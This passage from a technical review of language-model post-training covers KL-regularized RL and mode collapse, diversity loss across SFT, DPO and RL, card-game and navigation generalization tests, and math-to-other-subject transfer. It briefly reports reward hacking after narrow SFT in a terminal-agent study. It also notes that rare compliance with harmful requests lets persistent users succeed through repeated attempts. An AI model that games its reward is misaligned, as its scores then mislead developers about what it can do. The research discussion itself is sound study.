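$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

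$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this result to argue that the penalty prevents collapse, since every answer that the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability can be extremely small. For any two answers $a$ and $b$,

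$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives answer A half the time, B 30 percent of the time and C 20 percent of the time. A and B earn the same reward, and C earns 0.1 more. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used for summaries, C's odds against either of the others rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The optimal policy gives C 65 percent of the time, A 22 percent and B 13 percent. A and B keep their original ratio of five to three. With $\beta=0.01$, the factor is about 22,000, and the optimal policy gives C more than 99.9 percent of the time.

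In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) identify two ways this formula can cause mode collapse. First, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, which matters for RLHF because a reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score. Second, when rewards are equal, as they are for all correct answers in RLVR, the answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. If three correct solutions start at 30, 3 and 0.3 percent and all other answers are wrong, then with a weak penalty they end up at about 90, 9 and 0.9 percent. Lowering $\beta$ further does not change the ratios between them.

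GX-Chen and colleagues show that switching the KL penalty from reverse to forward also changes the target distribution, which may still be concentrated on a few answers. This complicates a common explanation of narrowing based on the direction of the KL divergence. Lambert describes reverse KL, the order used in the penalty, as tending to concentrate on one peak of a distribution, and forward KL as tending to cover all of them.

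However, the formula cannot explain why pass@k falls. In the RLVR example, all three correct solutions became three times as likely. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimal policy is at least as likely as the reference model to solve every training problem, so its pass@k on those problems cannot be lower at any $k$. A decline must come from how training proceeds in practice or from how updates on one problem affect another.

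Sampling is one likely cause of the narrowing. If a model uses one correct method 30 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, a batch of eight answers will include the common method 94 percent of the time and the rare one 8 percent of the time. Training therefore reinforces the common method far more often, and as that method becomes more probable, the rare one becomes less so. Chen and colleagues describe the same feedback loop.

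A KL penalty would counteract this drift, but many RLVR set-ups leave it out. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward causes the collapse and that the penalty only counteracts it. It proposes dividing the reward for an outcome by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that rare good outcomes count for more.

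### The stage of training that loses the diversity

SFT can narrow outputs even more than RL does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

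| Olmo 3 version (7B) | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | – | – | – | 93% |

Think was trained on about 2.3 million chains of thought written by just two other models, and it lost most of its diversity during SFT. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint but used data from a wider range of sources, and it recovered some of the lost diversity, so SFT can also broaden a model's outputs. The breadth of the data may explain why Kirk and colleagues found a large drop at the RL stage instead, because their SFT summaries came from many Reddit users. But Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the data while holding everything else fixed, so they can show only a correlation between the data and the pattern of diversity loss.

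The small changes in Think's diversity at the RL stage do not prove that RL is harmless, because Think had little diversity left to lose by then. On GSM8K, RL reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's. RL-Zero kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity, but this is not strong evidence that RL is harmless either. Its versions solved between 50 and 61 percent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. They may have kept the base model's diversity because training changed them very little, at least on this test.

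### Diversity among good answers

Some of the diversity in a model's outputs comes from making different mistakes, and losing that diversity is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues excluded it by measuring diversity again among only the correct answers, on tasks where answers can be checked. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, 83 percent of the measured loss remained. On mathematics, 57 to 64 percent remained. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, less than 10 percent remained, so nearly all of the loss there came from removing wrong programs. However, Think's correct programs still resembled one another closely on a measure of code structure.

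Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count only the diversity that a user could benefit from. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that described the inputs to a function but not what it should compute. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and two valid programs counted as different if they returned different outputs. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of programs sampled. For 100 creative writing prompts, a language model judged quality and similarity.

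On ordinary diversity metrics, preference-trained models often looked less varied than SFT models, especially if their training used RL. On the quality-adjusted measure, they scored higher than both SFT and base models. Both results can hold because, in the programming tasks, preference-trained models had less variety among their valid programs but wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more distinct ones. To use invented figures, 80 valid programs of 40 kinds are more useful than 20 valid programs of 18 kinds, even though a smaller share of the 80 is distinct.

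In some of these comparisons, the models differ in training data as well as training method. For Llama 2, Shypula and colleagues compared an SFT model from the Tülu project with Meta's own RL-trained chat model. The Llama 3.1 comparisons are cleaner because they include SFT and RL versions of Tülu 3. The threshold for a valid program is also low, so the result applies more to brainstorming than to hard problems with one right answer, like those in the pass@k experiments.

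### Rewards that preserve variety

If the objective causes the narrowing, changing the reward should reduce it. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely gives, just large enough for the optimal policy to give all good answers equal probability. With a KL weight of $\beta=0.05$, a correct answer that starts with a probability of 0.3 percent needs a bonus of about 0.23 to become as likely as one that starts at 30 percent. They report more diversity with no loss of quality. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes replacing the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the starting model.

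Another approach rewards variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that samples a group of answers, uses a classifier to decide which ones mean the same thing, and multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the others that differ from it. Because the two are multiplied, an unusual but bad answer earns little. On a test that counts distinct answers to the same prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.28 before training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. DARLING also had a higher win rate than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 (55.2 versus 48.7 percent).

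*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to answer under several numbered roles and rewards each answer for differing from the others if it meets a quality threshold. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 for the starting model. Without a role number, it answers in its standard way. This method uses RL on the model's own answers, so such training does not have to narrow a model's outputs if the reward also favors variety.

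### Consequences for unfamiliar inputs

Narrower output makes a model's behavior steadier but leaves fewer alternatives when its usual answer fails. Karouzos and colleagues measured examples of this drawback. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt per problem (87.7 against 81.2 percent) but fewer with 16 (95.7 against 98.2 percent), because its extra attempts mostly repeated the same solutions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking a single answer, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

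The idea that narrowing makes models generalize worse is an inference, because none of these experiments changes a task so that a model's usual method stops working and then tests whether a more varied model recovers. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which helps in practice only if someone can recognize the right answer. Correct answers that a model rarely gives are little help when it is deployed to answer once, with nobody checking.

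Rare answers can make a model less safe. If a model complies with a harmful request in 1 percent of attempts, a user who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding. At 0.01 percent, the chance is about 1 percent. Narrowing a model toward refusal should therefore help against persistent users, but this too is an inference, and it holds only if the narrowing carries over to requests unlike those in training.

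Some direct evidence suggests that narrowing carries over to new topics. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. They left all questions about work and family out of the training. The trained preference became dominant in those areas too, and it also appeared when models answered in their own words. SFT, DPO and RLHF all had this effect. For RLHF, Dierking and colleagues calculated the average reward over the answer options exactly instead of sampling answers, so chance variation in sampled answers cannot explain the result.

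The models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, including on topics left out of training. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training the models only to identify the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved their default preference.

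## The card-game and navigation tests behind "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (ICML 2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model to play a card game or navigate city streets. They then changed a rule so that the model's usual method no longer worked, and stated the new rule in the prompt. They also tested changes in what the model saw. On every out-of-distribution test, further RL improved the model's performance and further SFT made it worse. Researchers who later reran the experiments reproduced the result under changed rules, but attributed much of it to the SFT data and to how long SFT ran.

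### One hand of cards under two rules

In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's value exactly once to make 24. An ace counts as 1. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the OOD test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these cards.

Take the hand ace, 3, king, 6. Under the training rule the values are 1, 3, 10 and 6, and one solution is

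$$10 \times 3 - 6 \div 1 = 24.$$

Under the test rule the king is worth 13. The old equation now uses a 10 that isn't in the hand, and putting 13 in its place gives 33. A correct answer is

$$6 \times (13 - 1) \div 3 = 24.$$

The model therefore has to read the new rule and turn the king into 13, and then calculate with a number above 10, which never came up in training. We can't tell from a wrong answer alone which step the model failed.

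The sample test prompts that Chu and colleagues print also contradict themselves. The task description gives the new rule, but the output format description still counts face cards as 10. This may be a mistake in the figures. If the real test prompts had the same contradiction, some of the answers marked wrong were consistent with part of the prompt.

In the navigation task, the model gets written directions for a route and chooses one action at a time. A typical direction is "Turn right to face north." During training the correct action is to turn "north", and in the out-of-distribution test it is to turn "right". The switch requires very little new reasoning, because the directions contain the correct word under either rule.

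Both tasks also have an image version, in which the model must recognize the cards or street landmarks. Chu and colleagues used these versions for a second kind of OOD test, which kept the rules the same but changed the images. In the card game, they trained on black suits and tested on red ones. In the navigation task, they trained on routes in New York and tested on 18 routes in nine cities worldwide.

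### Training from a shared checkpoint

All the runs used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images. Chu and colleagues first trained it with some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO, and compared the two at equal computation. Each SFT example paired a prompt with one expert answer.

In the RL runs, the model also got several attempts. A program called a verifier checked each answer and, if it was wrong, added a message to the prompt saying so. The model then tried again, able to see its earlier attempts, up to five times in the card game and twice in navigation. In the card game, the reward was 5 for a correct equation, −1 for a legal equation with the wrong total, −2 for an equation with a number not in the hand, and −3 for any other illegal equation. In the image version, misreading the cards lowered the reward by a further 1.5.

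All these rewards depended on the training rule. Neither method gave the model practice or feedback on the test rule, so RL could not have taught it to treat a king as 13.

Under the changed rules, a hand of cards counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, while the navigation score is the percentage of single steps on which the model chose the expert's action. These are the OOD results:

| OOD test | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
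|---|---|---|---|
| Text cards, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Image cards, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Text navigation, left and right | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Image navigation, left and right | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Image cards, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Image navigation, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

### A small gain and a large collapse

RL raised every score, but its gain on the card game with new card values was small. In the text version, RL raised the share of hands solved from 11.5 to 15.0 percent, while SFT lowered it by 8.1 points. Most of the 11.6-point gap between the two models therefore came from SFT's decline. RL's 3.5-point gain could be due to chance, since the 95 percent margin of error would be about six points with 234 test hands, the number used in a later rerun. The gain is more convincing because RL also improved the other scores.

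The gap between RL and SFT is much larger in text navigation, at 90.5 points, and SFT's decline accounts for 79.5 of them. The model started at 80.8 percent accuracy under a rule it had not practiced, and SFT lowered that to 1.3 percent. This looks more like losing an ability than failing to acquire one.

The score may have fallen almost to zero partly because an early mistake can end a route. In one failure that Chu and colleagues print, the model answers the first direction with a compass heading and fails the whole route. Moving forward is the same action under both rules, so a model that got only the turns wrong should still get the forward steps right if it reached them. But the printed routes all begin with a turn, so a model that always used compass headings for turns would never reach those steps.

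Accuracy per step can also make navigation look easier than it is. If errors were independent, a model that gets 80.8 percent of steps right would complete about 12 percent of ten-step routes, and one that gets 91.8 percent right would complete about 42 percent. This makes RL's 11-point gain in text navigation more useful than it looks. But in the image version with left and right, neither method completed more than 1 percent of routes.

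In the visual tests, by contrast, most of the gap between RL and SFT comes from RL's improvement. The scores for other cities correspond to completing 3 of 18 routes at the start, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL. A gain of 11 routes is large even for such a small test. This is the paper's best evidence that RL can improve performance in new conditions, not just avoid making it worse.

The result for red suits is harder to interpret because it compares a model that learned the image version of the game with one that never learned it well. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT runs with different learning rates and with parts of the model frozen, and none showed a rising trend beyond 30 percent, even on the training rule. RL improved the model's recognition of the cards, whereas SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT concentrated on the reasoning tokens, which outnumber the tokens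 that name the cards. RL also had the separate penalty for misreading a card, which directly encouraged better recognition.

### Where RL failed too

RL needed a suitable starting point. When Chu and colleagues applied it to the base model without any SFT, no run improved. The model wrote long, disorganized answers that the verifier could not use. In one example, it was given a hand of cards and began writing a Python program to search for the solution. They note that this doesn't contradict DeepSeek's success with RL alone, since DeepSeek started from a different model.

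Other work fits this explanation. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), which concerns models that complete tasks by typing computer commands, RL without SFT gave the worst results with Qwen3-8B. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), SFT helps later RL mainly when the base model is weak, and can do harm when the base model is already strong.

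Too much SFT caused a different failure. Chu and colleagues started RL from an image-navigation checkpoint whose OOD accuracy had already fallen below 1 percent, and RL could not restore it. The model kept answering with compass headings, which makes sense because those headings were still correct during RL and earned full reward. RL seems to have preserved the habit of reading the rule in checkpoints that still had it, but offered no extra reward for relearning it.

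The gain from RL also depended on the repeated attempts. In a separate set of text-card experiments with equal computation, these were the improvements in OOD success:

| Maximum verification steps | Gain from RL, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 5.99 |

With one step, almost none of the OOD gain remained. This set-up resembles most RL on mathematics, in which the model gives one answer and receives one reward. So the card game provides little evidence that RL without repeated feedback helps a model adapt to a new rule.

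Chu and colleagues ran SFT on sequences that included wrong answers and verifier messages, to test whether it had failed only because its examples lacked them. OOD performance still declined, and they concluded that memorization comes from the nature of SFT, not from its data. But these more varied examples still used the same values for face cards, so the model could get every training example right while ignoring the rule.

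### Instructions that never vary

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this caused the collapse. If every training prompt contains the same rule, the rule doesn't help predict the correct answer. The model can learn to go straight from the cards to an equation and ignore the rule, and its training loss will be just as low.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares of a grid and cannot pull them. The Sokoban training examples always used the actions "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the prompt gave these actions new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. Renaming the actions does not change the puzzle's difficulty.

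After SFT on answers alone, neither model solved any Sokoban puzzles with renamed actions. To find out why, Lin and colleagues first measured how often the models' answers used the permitted names. The rate was high at the start of training but fell quickly as SFT went on.

They then built a "fake" version of each game, in which the prompt stated the new rule but the scoring program still applied the old one. A model should do about as well as usual on this version only if it ignores the new rule. On fake Sokoban, Qwen solved 93 percent of puzzles and Llama 90 percent, close to their scores on the original game (98 and 92 percent). On the fake card game, Llama solved 68 percent of hands, against 71 percent under the training rule. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they followed the old rule.

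The explanation does not fit every case. Qwen solved about a quarter of the hands in which the prompt set all face cards to 5 or to 7, but only 1 percent of the fake card games. It had partly kept the ability to use a new rule, so its failures must also have another cause.

Lin and colleagues then changed the SFT data. In Sokoban, they gave the four actions random names in each training example and stated the names in the prompt. In the card game, they used several sets of values for face cards, such as all 8, all 9, or 7, 8 and 9 in turn. They also tried example answers with a chain of thought, alone and together with the varied instructions. For comparison, they ran GRPO on models that had received ten steps of SFT on chains of thought. The results for Qwen on Sokoban, as percentages of puzzles solved, were:

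| Training | Original game | Actions named 1–4 | Actions named with random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, varied instructions | 91 | 89 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT, CoT | 100 | 80 | 22 | 28 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 100 | 40 |
| RL | 90 | 69 | 55 | 10 |

Varied instructions fixed most of the failure on renamed actions, and success in the fake game fell to zero. They did not help with the harder puzzles, where CoT mattered more. Lin and colleagues also tried adding a penalty during SFT for moving the model's parameters away from their starting values. This restored some rule following, but larger penalties lowered accuracy on the original games.

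The card-game results for Llama complicate the story:

| Training | Training rule | Face cards all worth 7 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, varied instructions | 82 | 72 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, CoT | 96 | 93 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, both | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL | 92 | 83 | 76 | 37 |

The fourth column is the rule that Chu and colleagues used in their OOD test. Varying the instructions raised success on this test only from 0 to 6 percent, although it worked well when face cards were worth 7. Success was also low, at 10 percent, when face cards were all worth 12. The remaining obstacle was probably arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the varied training examples did not include. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures reported by Chu and colleagues, but in their own results for this test, nearly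 all the improvement came from CoT.

CoT also mattered much more than the choice between SFT and RL. Chu and colleagues' RL model wrote only the card values and an equation, and it solved 15 percent of hands under this rule. Lin and colleagues' models used CoT and reached 76 percent with RL and 86 to 89 percent with SFT. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between the results with and without CoT is very large.

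Lin and colleagues took their CoT examples from Qwen3-8B after RL training on the same games, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and keeping the correct ones. Their SFT models therefore learned from reasoning that RL had already improved. This shows that SFT can teach a model a solution that generalizes, but not that SFT could have found that solution without RL. Hou and colleagues also used answers from an RL-trained model for their best SFT results on mathematics.

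The RL comparison on Sokoban was also weak. The reward was 1 only when the model chose the same move as the expert, so a different but equally good move earned almost nothing. Llama solved 43 percent of ordinary puzzles after this training, compared with 99 percent after SFT on CoT. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score across the tests, including the OOD ones, which a developer could not do without knowing what new conditions to expect.

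More varied SFT examples can also improve the results of later RL. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, a narrow SFT dataset and a more diverse one gave similar results before RL, but models that started with the diverse data did much better after it. In one experiment, RL after narrow SFT raised in-distribution scores but lowered performance on other tests. The paper treats this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model obtains high reward in a way the designers did not intend. With the same rewards, RL after diverse SFT improved performance on the other tests.

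### The early peak in SFT

In each main experiment, Chu and colleagues measured the benefit of RL starting from a single SFT checkpoint. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked out-of-distribution (OOD) performance throughout SFT and found that the choice of checkpoint affects the comparison between SFT and RL. They tested the same Llama model as Chu and colleagues, along with Qwen-2.5-7B, on the text versions of the card game and navigation. They also added a task that trained models to compute the rank of a matrix and then tested them on determinants.

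On all three tasks, RL beat the final SFT checkpoint, as in the original study, but an earlier SFT checkpoint beat RL. For Llama in the card game, the model had learned the answer format by about checkpoint 50. OOD accuracy peaked at checkpoint 140, then declined as SFT continued to checkpoint 1,100. At the peak, the model solved 17.5 percent of OOD hands within six attempts, slightly more than the 15.0 percent that Chu and colleagues reached with RL in up to five attempts, though the training runs were not identical.

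While out-of-distribution (OOD) performance declined, performance on the training rule kept improving, and so did the loss on new in-distribution hands. The usual check for overfitting would therefore not have detected the decline. Jin and colleagues call it "OOD forgetting" and suggest that the model became too specialized in the training rule.

Jin and colleagues also started RL from many SFT checkpoints. For Llama, RL recovered lost OOD accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and it generally did not exceed the early SFT peak. Within that range, the model solved roughly 40 to 80 percent of hands under the training rule. They argue that PPO needs a balance of successes and failures to learn from, and that too much SFT leaves the model with too little variety in its answers.

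Jin and colleagues offer a further reason for the recovery. A hand often has several solutions, but an SFT example contains only one. If the example for ace, 3, king and 6 is $10 \times 3 - 6 \div 1$, the SFT loss penalizes $10 \times 3 - 6 \times 1$ even though it also equals 24. The RL reward is the same for both. This could make RL less likely to tie a model to the exact wording of its examples, but they did not test this by comparing hands that have one solution with hands that have several.

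To see whether the pattern extends beyond artificial tasks, they trained two Qwen models on Open-R1, a public collection of reasoning examples, and then used DAPO, an RL method related to GRPO, on mathematics problems. The 7B model had these scores on six benchmarks that Jin and colleagues treated as OOD:

| Benchmark | SFT checkpoint with best OOD average | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
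| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

RL recovered about 3.5 of the 4.2 points the average had lost. In the 3B model, the average fell from 46.4 to 42.0 during SFT, and RL raised it only to 43.6.

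The averages combine very different results for different abilities. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, the 7B model finished well above its earlier SFT score, so RL did more than restore what SFT had lost. On IFEval, it recovered only 0.2 of the 9.2 lost points. Of the six tests, IFEval comes closest to measuring the ability that SFT damaged in the card game, which was following an instruction that differs from the training examples. The model also regained only part of what it had lost on safety. RL on mathematics therefore does not reliably repair every kind of damage from SFT.

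Comparing RL with SFT's early peak is also a demanding test for RL. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck, and a developer could find that checkpoint only by testing in the new conditions. If those conditions are unknown, RL may be more practical even if it never beats the best SFT checkpoint.

Jin and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' weight matrices. Any matrix can be written as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ (the singular vectors) give directions, and the numbers in $\Sigma$ (the singular values) give the strength of the transformation along them. When they restored the singular values from the OOD peak in the final SFT models, performance changed very little. Restoring the singular vectors had a much larger effect, and restoring certain layers or groups of vectors recovered OOD performance in Llama. Qwen was less sensitive.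 The loss of OOD ability therefore seems to depend on changes in direction, but this does not explain why RL helps. In the one matrix for which they plotted the total rotation from the starting model, the curves for SFT and RL were almost the same.

### More than 100 models of biology

Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, also found an early OOD peak, this time in biology. They trained more than 100 models by connecting small language models (Qwen3 with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, or Gemma 4 E2B) to existing models of DNA, gene activity or proteins. One OOD test was to explain how a genetic variant leads to disease through molecular pathways that were absent from training. Another was to pick the best of five genes as a drug target for hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer, after training on four other diseases. The third was to identify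 the functions of proteins from two species that were not in the training data.

With more passes through the same SFT examples, ID performance kept improving long after OOD performance peaked. On the DNA task, the smaller Qwen model's ID accuracy rose from about 68 percent after one epoch to 90 percent after 16. Its OOD accuracy peaked at about 73 percent after two to four epochs and fell to 68 percent by epoch 32. Fesser and colleagues report that OOD accuracy in the gene-activity experiments dropped about 18 points from its peak.

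Adding new examples did not have this effect. When they kept SFT to a single epoch and increased the number of protein examples from 4,000 to 20,000, the smaller model's OOD score rose from 0.11 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gains shrank as the dataset grew, but performance did not decline. This suggests that repeating the same examples caused most of the damage, which is another reason to doubt that SFT inevitably memorizes. SFT can also stop too early, as Ren and colleagues argue.

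Fesser and colleagues then ran RL from strong SFT checkpoints. During RL, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on the DNA task rose by about five points, and the larger Qwen model's OOD score on proteins rose by about 0.08. Most of the improvement came in the first few epochs.

They also varied how eight epochs of training were split between SFT and RL. On the DNA and gene-activity tasks, one to three epochs of SFT followed by RL gave the best OOD results. For DNA, OOD accuracy reached about 78 percent with such a mixture. With eight epochs of SFT alone, it was 71 percent for the smaller Qwen model and 68 percent for Gemma. RL alone did worse than the mixtures, especially on the OOD tests.

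The 78 percent is higher than the peak of about 73 percent in the smaller Qwen model's SFT-only runs, so RL may have beaten the best SFT result here. This is uncertain because the two DNA experiments used different amounts of data. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, RL generally did not beat the best SFT result. One possible reason for the difference is that the biology models were already fairly accurate after one epoch, so they could start RL near the OOD peak and still produce enough correct answers to reinforce. In the card game, the model was not yet good enough at that point for RL to work well.

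Each training run totaled eight epochs, but an RL epoch takes more computation than an SFT epoch because the model must generate several answers to each question. The results might be closer if SFT used the same amount of computation, with new examples instead of more passes, but Fesser and colleagues did not test this. They also scored only the final answers, so a model could have reached some of them by a shortcut instead of sound biological reasoning.

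## Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Transfer to a different subject is a harder test than the biology experiments, which changed the disease or the species but kept the same type of question. Researchers usually train models on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and then test them on programming, science and everyday requests. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that RL on mathematics improved performance in most other areas, while SFT often damaged it. Two studies from 2026 dispute the finding about SFT. Ren and colleagues trained for longer on better examples, and Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many answers to learn from as RL had.

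### The same questions for both methods

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 reasoning models that other developers had released. The RL-trained models kept or improved their abilities outside mathematics more consistently than the SFT-trained ones, across model sizes and families. But released models differ in their training data, so Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on a single base model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

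RL training used GRPO on a set of mathematics questions and rewarded correct final answers. SFT used only correct answers to the same questions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. There were two SFT datasets, one generated with Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode on and the other with it off. SFT therefore trained the model on a stronger model's reasoning, while RL trained it on its own repeated attempts.

The tests fell into three groups of four benchmarks: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine) and "non-reasoning" tasks such as conversation and following instructions. These are the average scores:

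| Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, thinking on | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, thinking off | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

On mathematics, RL scored only slightly higher than SFT with thinking on, but the gap was much larger on other tests. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model scored 29.7. RL raised this to 40.6, and SFT with thinking on lowered it to 21.9. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, RL left the score almost unchanged, while both SFT models lost about 27 points.

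### Problems with the transfer measure

To compare models that improved by different amounts in mathematics, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. It starts from the average relative gain over the base model in each group $g$ of benchmarks. If a group has $n$ benchmarks, and the score on benchmark $i$ is $s_i$ before training and $t_i$ afterwards, this gain is

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{t_i}{s_i} - 1\right).$$

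The index divides the gain outside mathematics by the gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}.$$

An index of 50 means the relative gain in the other group was half the gain in mathematics, and a negative index means performance in the other group got worse.

The index is unreliable when a model starts from a low score or improves little in mathematics. The SFT model with thinking off has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, by far the highest of the three, mainly because its gain in mathematics was small. One planning benchmark, ACPBench, also dominates the index for other reasoning. The base model scored 10.7 on it and all three trained models scored between 65 and 70, a relative gain of more than 500 percent.

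The published indices for other reasoning are 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT with thinking on. But applying the formula to the published scores gives about 84 for RL and 86 for SFT, so RL has no advantage on this measure. On the individual scores, which are more informative, RL is well ahead in programming, slightly ahead in science and medicine, and slightly behind in planning.

For non-reasoning tasks, the formula does reproduce the published indices of 29.3 for RL and −41.2 for SFT with thinking on, but some of the underlying scores are suspicious. On HaluEval, a model must answer yes or no to whether a text contains made-up information, so guessing would get about half of the questions right. The two SFT models scored 2.3 and 3.3 percent, and the base and RL models also scored below 50 percent.

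A model could hardly score 2 percent by misjudging the texts, so the SFT models probably failed to answer in a form that the scoring program accepted. Ren and colleagues' results support this explanation. In their tests, the same base model scored 54.7 percent on HaluEval, and 76.0 percent after one epoch of SFT on chains of thought from Qwen3-32B. Huan and colleagues' SFT models scored 1.7 and 5.3 on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, possibly for a similar reason. Failing to give a usable answer is a real problem for users, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the underlying knowledge. The decline on IFEval is more convincing because Ren and colleagues also found a decline, though a smaller one.

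Huan and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to smaller changes inside the model. They recorded the model's internal activity on the same inputs before and after training, reduced it to two dimensions and measured how far its center moved. On mathematics, the center moved 8.5 units after RL and about 20 after SFT. But on non-reasoning tasks, it moved almost as far after RL (36.9) as after SFT with thinking on (38.2), even though the RL model averaged 53.2 on those tasks and the SFT model 21.1. The size of the movement therefore can't explain the difference in scores on its own.

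### Eight epochs instead of one

Ren and colleagues suspected that earlier SFT runs had stopped too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on correct answers from Qwen3-32B, each with a long chain of thought, and tested it throughout eight epochs of training. The table shows averages over three runs, and the science test is GPQA-Diamond.

| Epochs | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Length of GPQA-Diamond answers, in tokens |
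|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
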